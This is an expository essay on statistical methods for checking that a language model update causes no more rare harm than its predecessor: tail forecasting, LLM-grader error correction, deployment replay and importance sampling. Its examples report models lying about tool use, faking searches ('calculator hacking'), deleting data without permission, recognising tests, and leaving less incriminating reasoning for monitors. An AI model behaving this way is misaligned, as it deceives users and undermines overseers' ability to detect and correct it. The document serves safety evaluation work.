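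Two models can make the same recommendation and still have different effects, because doctors tend to ignore a model that often raises false alarms. Chen and Oberst therefore assume *performance monotonicity*, which means that for a given recommendation, patients do no worse when the model performs better overall. This lets them use results from a weaker model as a lower limit for a stronger one. A trial of two models can't prove this assumption, but it can disprove it by showing that patients for whom the models agreed did worse with the stronger model.

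Accuracy was a bad surrogate for survival in their simulation. Their formulas imply that the most accurate new model was right 62.5% of the time and 48% of its patients survived. Another model was right only 47.5% of the time, but 71% of its patients survived. Many of the more accurate model's alerts were for patients who gained little from them, which could happen if doctors were already watching the obvious cases.

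A follow-up from the same group, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026), calls the original monotonicity assumption "likely invalid outside a narrow range of settings". Doctors who trust a model more will also follow it more often when it is wrong. The new assumption is that better performance helps patients when the recommendation is correct and hurts them when it is incorrect. This version works best when researchers can find out the correct answer for every patient in the trial.

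For rare harms, these limits are useful only if nearly all of the new version's recommendations have a match in the trial. If 1% have no match, the worst case is 1,000 harms per 100,000 patients from those alone. For the worst case to stay within 0.5 extra harms per 100,000, no more than 1 in 200,000 recommendations could be unmatched. An assistant that writes free text gives a new answer in nearly every conversation, so the method does not transfer to it directly. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes a related but more practical method. Researchers reuse the old trial's data where the two models agree and combine it with data from a new trial, which has to cover the cases where they disagree.

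### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a surrogate for use with language models that is informative even if no failure occurs in testing. It uses a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, and a test that took one answer would almost certainly record a refusal.

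The developer first estimates this probability for, say, 1,000 test queries and ranks them. The highest value shows roughly what to expect from the worst 1 in 1,000 queries, and the tenth highest what to expect from the worst 1 in 100. Each probability $p$ is then converted to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, extreme value theory suggests that its logarithm is close to a straight line for the highest scores:

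$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. For a release that will receive $n$ queries, they extend the line to the score that only 1 query in $n$ would exceed,

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

and convert that score back to a probability. For example, suppose the fitted line gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ for the worst 1 in 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ for the worst 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

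In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain the harmful output. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

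That may be good enough to warn a developer about a behaviour that testing has missed, but it is far too imprecise to show that a rate ratio is below 1.5. When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous query for a fixed budget, they chose correctly only 63% of the time, rising to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The risk from the worst query is also different from the harm rate, which is an average over all queries, so an update could make the worst query safer and still raise the harm rate.

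The method requires test queries that come from the same distribution as real use and include the kinds of query that will be worst after release. It also requires the line to stay straight beyond the test data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method to forecast the chance that a response to a real user prompt labelled toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

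Tests that miss a kind of query are a particular problem when comparing an update with its predecessor. If 1 in 10,000 queries is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none, while 100,000 conversations will include about ten. A candidate that is worse only on those queries would usually get the same forecast as its predecessor. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model may learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, and recommend checking it with measures not used in training.

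Other work from 2026 improves the probability estimates used in the forecast. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also produced estimates that the forecast could use, but only for outputs of a single token (a word or part of one).

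Angell and colleagues also showed how misleading a small test can be. With one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both gave harmful answers to 1.6%. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Wording mattered even more, as rephrasing one request raised the chance that another model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but they had split a collection of rephrased requests at random, so both halves probably contained versions of the same requests. Real users will also ask about things that are not in the test set.

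### Errors by automated graders

At this scale, developers usually rely on another language model to decide which answers are harmful, so this grader's verdict is itself a surrogate. As with the faulty harm detector described earlier, its false alarms can hide an increase in harm. If harm occurs once per 100,000 conversations and the grader catches every case but also raises 10 false alarms, a doubling of harm raises the measured rate only from 11 to 12. A developer that applied its margin of 1.5 to the measured rate would allow up to 16.5 flags per 100,000 conversations, so true harm could rise to 6.5 times its old level. If the candidate's style also led to 9 false alarms instead of 10, the measured rate would stay at 11 even though harm had doubled.

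The standard correction uses two properties of the grader. Its *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the measured rate $p$ is the sum of correct flags and false alarms, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

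Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction recommended in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With the exact values of $q_0$ and $q_1$, this recovers the true rates of 1 and 2 per 100,000. In practice the developer has to estimate them from conversations that people have labelled, and for rare harms the estimate has to be very precise. If the developer estimated 11 false alarms per 100,000 when the true number was 10, the predecessor's corrected rate would be zero. People would have to label 16 million harmless conversations to estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.25 per 100,000, which is half the permitted increase in harm.

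Having people check every flag takes much less work than having them read every conversation. In 9.6 million conversations with the predecessor, the grader would flag about 1,056, of which 96 would be real harms. Checking the flags removes the false alarms, but not the bias that arises if the grader misses more of one version's harms than the other's.

To estimate how many harms the grader misses, reviewers also have to look at conversations it did not flag. A random sample is nearly useless for this because, if the grader misses a fifth of the predecessor's harms, 100,000 unflagged conversations contain only 0.2 missed harms on average. The developer can instead sample more heavily from borderline cases and user complaints, recording the sampling rates. It can also test how many known harmful answers from each version the grader catches. It should estimate the grader's misses separately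 for each version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors on each.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that handle customer transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one batch of conversations it reported none. Dividing the number of flags by the grader's sensitivity can't correct for missed failures in that batch, because the result is still zero. Only independent human labels can put a limit on the true rate.

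### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI used several surrogates to measure rare and serious situations in its October 2025 update to ChatGPT. According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained such signs. These figures measure how often the situation arises, so they don't give the rate at which ChatGPT responds badly to it.

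The size of the improvement depended on the measure. OpenAI reported that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. Clinicians comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o found a reduction of 39% to 52%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, on a set of difficult test conversations, compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide. Failures fell by 89% and 61%, respectively. The measures used different cases and, for the clinicians, a different predecessor, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

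The difficult tests also tend to favor the new version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If two equally safe versions each fail on a different 1% of conversations, the old version will fail every case in a test built from its own failures, while the new one will pass nearly all of them. Such a test can show whether known faults are fixed, but a fair comparison needs cases that the developer chose without looking at either version's answers.

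Multiplying the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal intent by the 9% failure rate on the difficult tests gives 4.5 bad responses per 100,000 messages, but this could be far too high because, according to the addendum, these error rates do not represent average traffic. To estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly, OpenAI would need the failure rate on ordinary messages of this kind. It would still not know how often a bad response leads to someone being hurt.

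## Replaying recorded use through both versions

A developer can give recorded conversations to a candidate before release to see how it would have responded, a method known as *replay*. OpenAI, for example, could use its records to estimate how often a new version of ChatGPT would respond badly to ordinary messages. If the developer gives the predecessor the same conversations, differences between users can't explain a difference between the versions. This comparison may also require observing far fewer harms than a comparison between two separate groups of users.

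### The procedure

The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. For each one, it deletes everything that came after that message in the conversation. Each version then writes the next response, and a grader decides whether each response is harmful without knowing which version wrote it.

Generating new responses from the predecessor is worthwhile, even though the records already contain its original ones, because a replay never matches the live product exactly. The search tool may return different results, for example, or the developer's standing instructions to the model may have changed. If such differences raise the harm rate by half, a candidate exactly as safe as its predecessor will look 50% worse when compared with the predecessor's original responses. Running both versions through the same setup removes this error, as long as the setup changes both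 harm rates by the same factor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a replay of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a replay of GPT-5.5.

### Why using the same inputs helps

Suppose that in a replay the predecessor fails on 30 inputs and the candidate fails on 32, including 25 on which both fail. The estimated ratio of the candidate's failures to the predecessor's is 32/30, or about 1.07. The predecessor alone fails on 5 inputs and the candidate alone on 7, so the versions differ on only 12. If the sample happens to contain more inputs than usual on which both fail, both counts rise together and the ratio hardly changes.

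With $x$ candidate failures, $y$ predecessor failures and $a$ inputs on which both fail, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y} - \frac{2a}{xy}}.$$

Without the last term, this is the formula for two separate groups of users. In the example, $s$ is $\sqrt{12/960}$, or 0.112, and the upper bound on the ratio is $1.07 \times e^{1.96 \times 0.112} = 1.33$. An analysis that ignored the pairing would have a standard error of 0.254 and an upper bound of 1.76. The same data therefore meet a margin of 1.5 only if the developer uses the pairing. (Twelve inputs are few for this approximation, but a score test, which copes better with small counts, also rejects a ratio of 1.5, with a p-value of 0.005.)

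If the versions are equally safe and a fraction $q$ of the inputs on which each one fails also make the other fail, the number of failures needed is multiplied by $1-q$. For a margin of 1.5, the test needs about 96 failures per version with no overlap, 48 with 50% overlap and 19 with 80%. For a harm on 1 in 100,000 inputs, 80% overlap reduces the sample from 9.6 million inputs to 1.9 million.

Random outputs make the overlap smaller. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can fail on an input once and handle it safely the next time. Suppose both versions are vulnerable to exactly the same inputs and fail on each of them 10% of the time. The candidate will then fail on only a tenth of the inputs where the predecessor failed, and the requirement drops only from 96 failures to 86. Repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues suggests that failure probabilities this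 low may be common.

The developer can recover some of the benefit by generating several responses to each input. In the 10% example, ten responses per input would reduce the sample from 8.6 million recorded inputs to 860,000, although each version would still have to generate 8.6 million responses. This works only if the two versions are vulnerable to the same inputs, because extra responses can't make up for having too few inputs when each version has its own weak points. Always choosing the most likely next word would remove the randomness and increase the overlap, but the test would then no longer measure the product people use.

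OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations using Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of responses as unrelated rather than paired, and looked for differences significant at the 10% level. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed responses about mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI found no other significant change in disallowed content, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the other categories stayed within a margin. If both models answered the same conversations, a paired analysis could have given narrower intervals from the same data.

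### OpenAI's study of replay

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replay predicts what happens after a release. The OpenAI team analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. An AI grader checked responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and nine were mainly forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about the use of tools.

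The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved its replay setup and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted these forecasts to the results.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The team compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the three updates, there were 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

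That comparison somewhat overstates replay's advantage. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about what chance would give. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so it can't pick out the forecasts that are more likely to be right.

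Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5×, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate was 10. An error that large uses up the whole margin in the running example, and half the errors were larger.

In the main registered test, replay failed to beat a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The team scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of cases that later occurred. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). These six behaviours, with rates per 100,000 responses, show how uneven it was:

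| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, while a forecast of no change would have missed it. Replay's worst failure was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled. A developer relying on that forecast would have released a worse model, believing it was better.

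After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the numbers they had registered, and correcting them weakened their results. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change look worse. The other made the difficult prompts look worse. Before the corrections, replay predicted rates better than the difficult prompts in 8 of 9 categories. Afterward it did so in 6 of 9, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. The team no longer calls that result confirmatory. Reporting these corrections in full makes the rest of the study easier to trust.

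### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay setup differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the rate in that replay and the model's live rate comes from the setup. The difference between that replay and the one on GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in conversations. The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the setup halves the measured rate and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast will be 75% of the true rate.

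The setup caused most of the largest errors. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect setup the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the live product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a setup more easily than predict how people will use a new model.

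If the replay setup distorts both versions' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them is unaffected. But the distortion may not be the same for both. Calculator hacking, for example, depends on a tool, so a replay with an unrealistic browser could hide a fault that only the candidate has.

By July 2026 the setup was more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for deception and similar behaviours, though several errors in the latter group were too large to be chance. OpenAI had also changed its methods so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, which undermines one of replay's main attractions. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift from difficult prompts to real traffic but noted that many measurements in the system card were incompatible with earlier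 ones. All the published checks of this method against live traffic seem to come from OpenAI, so independent replication would be valuable.

### When the predecessor's own rate varies

The study also found that the rate of the median behaviour varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one release and the next. For the quarter of behaviours with the largest swings, releases made more difference.

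This makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Suppose the predecessor's weekly harm rate varies between 0.8 and 1.4 per 100,000, and the candidate's is steady at 1.3. The candidate will look 63% worse than the predecessor in its best week and 7% better than the predecessor in its worst.

Some of the variation was probably chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about three times. OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during the deployments, which may have caused some of the variation. A developer therefore has to specify which configuration of the predecessor it is using, as well as which model.

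Replaying both versions on the same conversations keeps changes in traffic from affecting the comparison, but the ratio could still depend on which week the conversations came from. The developer can check this by calculating the ratio for each of several weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and later concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

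### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To measure how recognisable replay was, the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each group of traditional evaluations. It identified most of those evaluations by exam-style questions and other obvious features of their format. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored in 0.12% of live conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In traditional evaluations, the figure ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

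Synthetic conversations are harder to make convincing, especially for newer models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared synthetic safety tests of Anthropic's Claude models with real transcripts. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the synthetic conversation seemed more realistic than the real one 14% of the time, and 27% after a round of criticism and revision. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 47% and 51%.

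Replay has a clear advantage in realism, but averages over hundreds of thousands of mostly harmless conversations don't show whether the few dangerous ones seem real to the model. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent is harder because it acts on things outside the conversation. It may edit files, run programs and send requests over a network, sometimes making hundreds of tool calls in one task. The developer can't let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, since it might delete someone's data.

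Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses instead. They gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees by showing a model a real record and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. At first, the model picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

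In later tests, the simulated record won 47.5% of the time for GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026) and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure may not mean that the simulation became less realistic, because the judging model had also changed. A bigger concern is that the original record helps least when the candidate acts differently from its predecessor, which is when a new kind of harm is most likely to appear.

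For coding agents, OpenAI ran both versions on every recorded task, as a paired analysis requires. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. This is good evidence that replay can detect when an agent has become worse.

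OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the next comparison, a replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for such serious actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it reads the model's written reasoning and the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be about 30%. To account for the whole difference, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra's serious actions as Sol's.

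*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a less ambitious use of simulation. The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations, where some of the tools' responses are made up. Running 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and these tests have caught failed tool calls and a configuration error. But 100 conversations without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%, and Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

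### Public conversations for outside reviewers

Outside reviewers usually can't see a company's private conversations with users. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in live use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat replays correctly predicted 64% of the time which one would misbehave more.

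*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis of five models, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they give a model little chance to mishandle a long task.

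Outside reviewers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't read it, the average error for deception and similar behaviours rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated safety-testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. Petri tests for much more serious misbehaviour, so the agreement could mean that everyday failures help predict serious ones. It could also mean that ordinary failures largely determine Petri's scores. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

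WildChat can help a reviewer spot a large change in a common behaviour, but it's too small to show that the new version is no worse in the running example. If each version responded once to each of WildChat's million conversations, a rate of 1 harm in 100,000 inputs would produce about 10 harms per version. A test with a margin of 1.5 needs about 19 per version, even if the two versions share 80% of their failures.

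### Uses that replay misses

Recorded conversations show how people used the predecessor. If the candidate is better at medical questions, people may ask it more of them, and a replay won't include that increase. It also won't include requests, such as to send a bank transfer, that nobody made because the predecessor couldn't carry them out.

In most replays, the candidate also writes only one response, and the predecessor wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose a user develops a delusion over 20 messages, and the predecessor expresses doubt at the third. A candidate that would have agreed from the start may look safer than it is, because it takes over a conversation that already contains that doubt. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful gain in accuracy from simulating several turns. That result may hold for common faults but not for rare ones that build up slowly.

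Replaying single responses also means measuring harm per response instead of per conversation. If conversations average ten responses, 1 harm in 100,000 conversations is 1 harm in a million responses. A developer that replayed one response per conversation would need 19 million conversations instead of 1.9 million, even if the two versions shared 80% of their failures. OpenAI says its study could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and this harm would be five times rarer than that.

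New kinds of harm are also hard to find at these rates. The audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was a fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 live conversations after release and found no new type of misbehaviour. The team calculated that this rules out only new types that occur at a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000, and only if the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times.

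A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which harm is likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but they warn that this won't help if the recorded conversations never prompt the new behaviour.

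## Simulating dangerous cases and reweighting the results

In a uniform replay, both versions would handle nearly all the inputs correctly. A developer can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then reweighting the results to match real frequencies. In the running example, this can cut the number of tests a thousandfold if the developer knows which cases are dangerous, but an update can change which ones are.

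### Testing each group separately

In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides conversations into groups, tests each group separately and combines the results according to each group's share of real use. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of conversations and has a true failure rate of $p_g$. If the version fails $x_g$ of the $n_g$ tests in that group, the estimated overall rate and its variance are

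$$\hat p = \sum_g w_g\,\frac{x_g}{n_g}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}.$$

Suppose 0.1% of the assistant's conversations are risky, and the predecessor fails in 1% of those and never in the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations yields one failure on average and has a 37% chance of yielding none. A sample of 100,000 risky conversations yields about 1,000 failures, enough to estimate the overall rate with a relative standard error of about 3%. For a margin of 1.5, the developer needs 96 failures per version, which it can expect from 9,600 risky conversations or 9.6 million uniformly sampled ones.

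The thousandfold saving depends on the assumption that the other 99.9% of conversations are safe, and checking that assumption takes enough trials to cancel most of the saving. If those conversations fail at a rate of 1 in a million, they add a tenth to the overall rate. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million harm-free trials to show that their rate is below 1 in a million. A developer willing to allow 4 in a million needs only 750,000 trials, but then the risky group can contribute at most 1.1 per 100,000 if the total is to stay below 1.5 per 100,000.

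The predecessor's long record may show that its ordinary conversations are safe, but it is weak evidence that the candidate's are. If the update introduced a fault that causes harm in 1 of 100,000 ordinary conversations, the overall rate of harm would double, but the results in the risky group would not change.

The developer also needs a way to recognise risky conversations. If its classifier labels a tenth of them as safe, those missed conversations make up 0.01% of all use. At a failure rate of 1%, they cause harm in 1 in a million conversations overall, which is the rate the developer was trying to rule out. Testing only the flagged conversations would not detect this harm.

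### Giving each case its own weight

*Importance sampling* generalises this idea. If case $x$ occurs with probability $f(x)$ in real use and the developer tests it with probability $q(x)$, each failure counts with weight $f(x)/q(x)$. With $h(x)=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x h(x)\,\frac{f(x)^2}{q(x)} - p^2\right).$$

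The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, as long as every case that could fail has some chance of selection. Its variance is small if the developer tests cases roughly in proportion to the harm they contribute, but becomes very large if $q(x)$ is tiny for a case that fails in real use.

For example, suppose the developer runs 200,000 tests, half of them on risky conversations. Each risky failure has a weight of 0.002, so 1,000 of them give the expected rate of 1 in 100,000. A failure in an ordinary conversation has a weight of about 2, so just one doubles the estimate. The developer can't safely dismiss that failure as a fluke, because it could equally be the only sign of a new fault.

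### Rare answers from language models

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a question it usually handles safely by sampling answers from an unsafe copy of the model. They compute the average difference in the model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples and add it to the copy's activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. A grader marks the copy's answers, and they weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer with a probability of $10^{-9}$ under the original and $10^{-5}$ under the copy counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer.

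They can keep the weights from varying too much by mixing some of the original model's word probabilities into the copy's, or by having the copy write only the opening and the original write the rest. They chose these settings using a tenth of the test questions.

The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per question. Those would include only one harmful answer on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the check is much weaker for the rarest failures than for more common ones.

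A method that is right on average can also be far off in almost every test. Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmful answer to a question: blunt instructions with probability 1 in 100,000, and subtly wrong advice with probability 4 in 100,000. The unsafe copy gives blunt instructions half the time but subtly wrong advice only once in 10,000 answers. In 95% of tests with 500 answers, the subtly wrong advice never appears and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other tests, it appears once and the estimate is about 16 times too high.

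This matters when an update replaces blunt failures with subtle ones, because the candidate would usually look safer than it is. A developer can reduce the risk by making several unsafe copies in different ways and checking that they agree. It can also take harmful answers from one version and calculate how likely the other version is to write them.

The other source of rarity is that few questions trigger the harm. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied small models that produce a given output only on very rare inputs. Importance sampling over inputs gave better estimates than random sampling, and usually better ones than a method that fits a curve to the model's internal scores and extrapolates. To estimate a harm rate for real use, a developer has to account for both sources of rarity at once.

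### Replacing an aircraft safety system

Aviation regulators have had to decide whether a new automated safety system was good enough to replace an old one when the harm was too rare to count. Large aircraft carry TCAS II, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its intended successor is ACAS Xa. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, while ACAS X uses a table of actions that a computer optimised, with a large penalty for near collisions and small penalties for alerts (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

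Researchers compare such systems on simulated *encounters*, the last minute or so before two aircraft pass each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built a model of US encounters and a method of sampling from it to estimate collision risk. Researchers fit such a model to radar records to capture how altitude, speed, turns and climbs vary together, then use it to generate new encounters with the same statistics. The laboratory also ran 500,000 simulated encounters to test an earlier update, version 7.1 of TCAS II.

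The European comparison is in EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). EUROCONTROL, which helps manage European air traffic, adapted the American model using 12 million flight hours of radar data. TCAS was already operating in those flights, so EUROCONTROL removed the effect of TCAS instructions from the recorded paths. Otherwise the new system would have been tested on encounters that TCAS had already made safer.

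The study counted *near mid-air collisions* as the harm, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. It generated only encounters in which the aircraft would pass within 500 feet horizontally. Both systems give only vertical instructions, which rarely change the horizontal distance much, so the encounters it left out had little chance of becoming near mid-air collisions. This is a much better reason for skipping cases than a classifier's label that a conversation is ordinary.

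EUROCONTROL ran the old system, TCAS II, and the new one, ACAS Xa, on the same 9 million encounters, representing about 30 billion flight hours. The *risk ratio* is the rate of near collisions with a system divided by the rate without one. It was 4.9% for TCAS II and between 3.7% and 4.2% for ACAS Xa, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. The near-collision rate was therefore 16% to 24% lower with ACAS Xa, which also issued about 60% fewer instructions to pilots.

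One increase in risk was not visible in the total. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, the risk ratio rose from 0.36% with TCAS II to as much as 0.46% with ACAS Xa, an increase of up to 28%. EUROCONTROL could establish such a small absolute difference because it devoted 6.6 million of the 9 million encounters to this group. Its criteria allowed a marginal loss in one altitude band if the overall benefit was substantial, and it recommended accepting ACAS Xa.

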